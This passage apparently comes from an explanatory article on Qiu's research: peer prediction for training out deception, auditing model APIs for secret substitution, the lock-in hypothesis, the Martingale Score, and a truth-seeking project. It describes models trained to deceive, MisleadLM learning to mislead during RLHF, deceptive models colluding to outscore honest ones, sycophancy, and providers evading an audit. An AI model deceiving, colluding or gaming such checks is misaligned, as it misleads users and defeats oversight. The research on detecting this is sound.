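A shared prior is unrealistic for models trained on different data, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their second theorem, which is new, allows priors to differ as long as they are independent draws from the same distribution and do not differ without limit. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Intuitively, a lie designed for one listener is less useful against a large and varied group. The theorem holds with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

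(16K/ε) · log(K/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. K is the sum of two limits, one on how much any answer can reveal about another and one on how far the priors can differ.

For a question with four options, K = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. Free-form questions require far more because they have so many possible answers. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem does not cover it. Smaller groups may still work, since the bound is sufficient but not necessary.

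### Training and evaluation with a weak expert

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine, and required free-form answers. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. To create a dishonest model, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it with direct preference optimization, using 120,000 pairs of answers in which one answer had a high peer prediction score and the other a low one.

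The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many as the model in training. The repair recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a model judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The scored answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, only one of which was instructed to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny expert can pick out useful training examples when most participants are honest. Because the team fixed the pairs before training, the experiment does not show what a model would do if it could keep adapting its answers to the score.

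In a separate test, the team gave copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions and checked how well the scores identified the honest copies. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

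Qiu and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so a witness adds little. A weak juror depends on the witness, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more harm.

To check whether the method simply favours answers that resemble the majority's, the team tested it with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and found a similar pattern. The pattern also appeared with MisleadLM, a model that learned during ordinary RLHF to mislead people, without being instructed to deceive. These tests make the result more convincing, but they do not rule out every problem with relying on agreement.

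### When agreement rewards error

The theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, not a group that colludes. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when the participants were evenly split, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a participant that switched to honesty while the others stayed the same generally raised its score.

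Sincere errors are a separate problem. If most participants share a misconception, an answer that repeats it can help the expert predict the others, and the formula does not distinguish it from a widely known truth. The results by subject are consistent with this. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that participants' priors differ less in scientific subjects. Shared misconceptions could also explain the pattern, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

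The correlation between score and correctness also depended on the choice of expert. Across individual answers from participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, it was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend to be low because an answer is either right or wrong while the score is continuous, but this does not explain a negative value.

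They recommend testing possible experts on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it assumes that an expert that works on those questions will also work on the harder ones nobody can check. Peer prediction also takes more compute than a model judge, with the full question set needing 20 to 80 GPU hours rather than 10 to 30. Qiu later used mutual predictability differently, as a measure of consistency.

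### Auditing model APIs

Qiu's other ICLR 2026 paper, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye et al., 2026), presents a way to detect whether a provider has secretly substituted a different language model. Many people use language models through an API, an interface that returns answers without giving access to the model itself, so a provider could switch to a cheaper compressed version or one with altered behaviour without telling them. Qiu is third of nine authors, after Xiaoyuan Zhu and Yaowen Ye, whom he had thanked for their comments on *Representative Social Choice*.

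The tester runs an authentic copy of the model and, for each prompt, uses a numerical score to rank the API's answer among several from the copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an uneven spread of ranks over many prompts suggests a substitute. Zhu and colleagues tried the test against compression, harmful fine-tuning, complete replacement and hidden prompts that bypass safeguards. With a limited number of queries, it detected substitutions better than earlier methods.

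The test requires an authentic copy of the model, so it works only for openly released models. Zhu and colleagues also did not test it against a provider that knows exactly how it works, and such a provider might send the most revealing prompts to the real model.

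## Testing lock-in and measuring truth-seeking, 2025–2026

Qiu's two funding proposals left open how AI could lock in the beliefs of a whole society. He took up that question in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, published at ICML 2025, another leading machine learning conference. Zhonghao He of Cambridge contributed equally, and the other authors are Tejasveer Chugh of Stanford and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the Foresight Institute and other sponsors funded the project.

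Qiu and colleagues study the human-AI feedback loop, in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people and learn them again. They hypothesize that the loop will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift. They examine this hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

### Counting the same evidence twice

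The model has N agents (one AI and N − 1 users) who all try to estimate the same number μ. At each step, every agent measures μ with random noise. An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements. The precision of that belief, a measure of confidence, is the number of measurements divided by the variance of the noise.

Each agent also combines its private belief with what it hears from others to form an aggregate belief. Users hear only from the AI, which hears from every user. Each source counts in proportion to its precision, with less weight if the agent doesn't fully trust it. Suppose a user's own measurements give an estimate of 10 with precision 4, while the AI reports 14 with precision 20. If the user counts only a fifth of the AI's precision, both sources have a weight of 4, and the user's aggregate belief becomes 12 with precision 8.

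The AI then learns from this 12 as if it were new evidence, although half its weight came from the AI itself. When the AI reports back, the user likewise mistakes the report for independent evidence.

Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. If the AI's belief has precision q, each user adopts λ₂q of it, and the AI takes back λ₁λ₂q from each of the N − 1 users. One round trip therefore multiplies old confidence by

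(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is below 1, the echoes die away and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while the precision from new measurements grows only linearly, so the earliest measurements and their errors determine the outcome. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of converging on the truth is then zero. All 15 numerical runs with the product at 1.1 settled on a wrong value, whereas runs at 0.9 approached the right one.

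With N = 101, there are 100 users and the product is 100λ₁λ₂. Trust of 0.05 each way gives 0.25, and trust of 0.1 gives exactly 1, the threshold. Trust of 0.2 gives 4, so old confidence quadruples with each round trip.

The printed theorem uses the symbol for private beliefs, which cannot be right, because a private belief is an average of independent measurements and converges on the truth whatever the AI does. The proof is about aggregate beliefs, for which the result holds.

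The theorem also does not give the size of the error, since "false" means only that the estimate is not exactly μ. For 101 agents with trust of 0.2 each way, the model's equations give a typical final error of less than a tenth of a single measurement's error, because the AI pools everyone's early measurements. The group can no longer improve its estimate, but the estimate need not be far off unless people's early errors are in the same direction. The model assumes that there is a right answer, so it fits factual beliefs better than the moral values that first concerned Qiu.

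Qiu and colleagues call the threshold "relatively weak", but whether it is depends on how trust changes with the number of users. If the AI gave each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would shrink to λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. They acknowledge in a footnote that people do give each voice less weight in a larger group, and that a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. In an appendix, they extend the proof to trust that differs between users and changes slowly, which excludes a sudden loss of trust. They also leave open how far fact-checking, or abilities that models acquire without human data, would counteract the loop.

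### A simulated population

In the simulation, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. One was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. The others were the decline of public discourse since 2016, the benefits of a shrinking population and *Citizens United*, a court ruling on campaign spending.

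In each round, the authority read a person's view along with views from the group and chose one of the existing views. The person, instructed to trust the authority to a certain degree, then restated their view in under ten words. GPT-4.1 placed every view on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On the Ginsburg question, the group began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and converged near 0.9 after 200 rounds. Views on all four topics ended near 0.9 or 0.1, and the pattern held across eight runs.

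The prompts explain part of this result. They told each person that the authority had expertise, and instructed them to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. The authority had to choose one existing view, so it could not propose a compromise. Because the same small model simulated every participant, the group may also have drifted toward that model's biases. The simulation introduced no new evidence about the topics, so it shows opinions converging but does not test whether facts could make them diverge again. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include such evidence.

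### The WildChat study

The real conversations came from WildChat, a dataset from a site that mirrored ChatGPT. It covers 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over 12 months. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. They used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts and pick out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They then sorted the concepts into a tree, with specific ideas at the bottom and broad clusters at the top.

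Their main measure, lineage diversity, takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and S the size of that cluster, the diversity is

(log T − log of the average of T/S) / log T.

Suppose a tree has 10,000 concepts and every pair meets in a cluster of 100. Then T/S is 100, and the diversity is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. If every pair meets only at the top of the tree, the diversity is 1.

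The first hypothesis was that diversity falls over time. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Qiu and colleagues considered whether users had moved specialised work from one model to the other, but that would not explain why the trends for value-laden concepts differed.

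The second hypothesis was that the trend turns downward whenever the site switches to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches with data. For the last GPT-3.5 version, though, most alternative measures showed no significant downward bend, and one pointed upward. In the published abstract, Qiu and colleagues describe "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", although this test measures changes in slope, not drops.

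They also followed the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for language, time and other factors. All six estimated effects of a version change were negative, but only two were significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030). The estimate for the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07), and the other three had p-values from 0.35 to 0.98.

Qiu and colleagues call this "early-stage evidence" and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version changes a model's style, abilities and refusals together, so a change in the trend when versions switch does not show that training on users' beliefs caused it. The measure also tracks the topics people write about rather than their beliefs. Two users who argue opposite sides of the same question would look alike, and a user who applies one dogma to many subjects would look diverse.

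Evidence is also divided on the nearest precedent, whether recommender systems create echo chambers. Some experiments cited in the paper found that they do, others did not, and systematic reviews have reached no firm conclusion. Qiu and colleagues propose randomized trials. AI companies could run these on their own chatbots, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

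### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, proposed a way to measure whether language models stick to their own beliefs when they reason. The measure doesn't require knowing the right answers. Zhonghao He and Qiu are equal first authors, and Hirokazu Shirado and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University supervised the work.

The method relies on a rule of rational belief, the martingale property. A rational reasoner who thinks an event 80% likely may move to 90% or 70% after considering more evidence, but cannot expect in advance to move one way on average. A reasoner who could foresee a rise should have started higher. For a large set of questions, the paper therefore fits the line

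change in belief = β₁ · (prior belief) + β₀ + error,

and the estimate of β₁ is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model moves from 0.2 to 0.17 on one question, stays at 0.5 on another and moves from 0.8 to 0.83 on a third. The changes are −0.03, 0 and +0.03, so the slope is 0.06/0.6 = 0.1. A positive score means that the model tends to become surer of whatever it already leaned toward, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

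He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, r/ChangeMyView debates and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. They used GPT-4o to estimate the belief expressed at every step of each reasoning trace. When models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 per step in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 in the debates.

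The three negative scores all came from paper review, under a prompt that told models to argue only for their existing belief. These scores are puzzling because that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. Asking models to think critically made almost no difference on average (0.072, compared with 0.075 with no special prompt). Having a model debate a copy of itself reduced entrenchment, and DeepSeek R1 showed less entrenchment than the other models.

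A predictable change is not always a sign of bias. If a model's first guesses are too cautious, say 70% for events that happen 90% of the time, good reasoning will predictably raise them. The best reply to this objection is that He and colleagues found a link between the Martingale Score and forecasting accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 50% earns 0.25. Models with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those near 0.04 did worse. The main text extends this link to paper review, but He and colleagues concede among their limitations that they did not demonstrate it there.

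The experiments covered only models reasoning on their own, without searching for outside evidence or talking with a human. They do not test the lock-in loop, but they make one part of the mechanism more plausible, since a model whose beliefs become more entrenched as it reasons could pass false confidence on to users.

### Truth-seeking at Anthropic

The Martingale Score became one of several measures in a project from Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows programme. *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, a January 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, presents the results. The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny provided mentorship. The posts are very likely Qiu's work, since his Foresight Institute biography describes him as an Anthropic fellow who works on human truth-seeking, and the project builds on his paper with He.

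The series starts from the premise that models could do mathematics, write code and review literature, but could not do good philosophy or theoretical alignment research. That was a judgement about models in January 2026. Many of the models the project tested were older, and those used for three of the measures dated from before mid-2024.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, the main post, defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own learned beliefs through reasoning. Its example is a chatbot in 1543, trained mostly on church texts, that is asked whether Copernicus is right that the Earth moves around the Sun. A dishonest chatbot privately thinks he is right but denies it to avoid angering a clergyman. An honest one may sincerely deny it because the Pope does. A truth-seeking one notices that astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope's word,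 and asks whether the theory can predict new ones.

A model should not abandon its beliefs at random, but outside fields such as mathematics it is hard to specify which changes lead toward the truth. The post therefore lists seven failures that truth-seeking excludes:

- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail;
- putting acceptability ahead of the evidence;
- repeating common wisdom in place of new ideas;
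- confirmation bias, which the Martingale Score measures;
- latent sycophancy, in which a user's stated opinion makes the model's reasoning worse;
- inconsistent beliefs about different questions;
- claims too vague to be disproved or to predict anything.

The team found a promising measure for all but the last. For the first three, it used a language model judge that runs a debate before scoring. On a set of hard conceptual questions, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.595.

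To measure consistency, the team used mutual predictability, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had proposed in 2025. It resembles peer prediction, but a judge model predicts each of a model's answers from that model's answers to other questions. The results correlated strongly with rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Larger judges worked better if they had only been pre-trained, but worse if they had also been trained to follow instructions. The post suggests that instruction training teaches models what people like, while pre-training teaches them what is true. By that reasoning, however, LMArena votes are a doubtful standard for truth-seeking, because they too record what people like.

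### What training changed

When the team trained a model on one measure of truth-seeking and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Two combinations transferred well. Training for consistency on conceptual questions made models less confused about them, and training for accurate forecasts made forecasts more consistent. Across system prompts, accuracy in forecasting did not correlate with accuracy in paper review. The post concludes that truth-seeking is a cluster of abilities, which developers must measure and train separately for now.

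System prompts were the only intervention that helped consistently, but the effect was modest. In forecasting, the average Brier score (lower is better) ranged from 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts, while models that differed about a hundredfold in size ranged from 0.20 to 0.27. A crowd of human forecasters scored 0.15.

The other successful methods each helped with part of the problem:

- In bootstrapping, a model answers a set of questions and then repeatedly rewrites each answer with all the others in view. This needs no correct answers, and it made models less inclined to put acceptability first.
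- In reasoning coverage training, the reward is the share of considerations in a human answer that the model also mentions. A model that names three out of four earns 0.75 and loses nothing for adding its own.
- On forecasting questions with known outcomes, reinforcement learning on the Brier score made forecasts better calibrated and better at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

Reasoning coverage training produced large gains, including on new subjects and other measures. The team attributed these gains to much longer reasoning, and thought the models had become better at brainstorming without clearly improving in judgement. The reward encourages brainstorming because an extra consideration can raise the score but never lower it. Following this with the forecasting training, which might have improved judgement, worked poorly. The post presents all these results as groundwork,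 not as conclusive.

The project also released its code as an early beta called TruthSeekingGym, which *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* introduces. Researchers can use it to run models on sets of questions, score their reasoning and then train them on those scores. TruthSeekingGym is closer to the reasoning-driven alternative in the ProgressGym paper's appendix than to ProgressGym itself.

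### Position and other work in 2026

In March 2026, Qiu's Foresight Institute biography listed him as an Anthropic AI Safety Fellow in London. He also worked part-time as a mentor in two research training programmes, the Algoverse AI Safety Fellowship and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. The biography describes his work as focused on how AI alignment can advance human truth-seeking and moral progress, which he considers the most important problem of our time. The most recent papers under his name in ML Anthology are the two from ICLR 2026, on peer prediction and on auditing model APIs.
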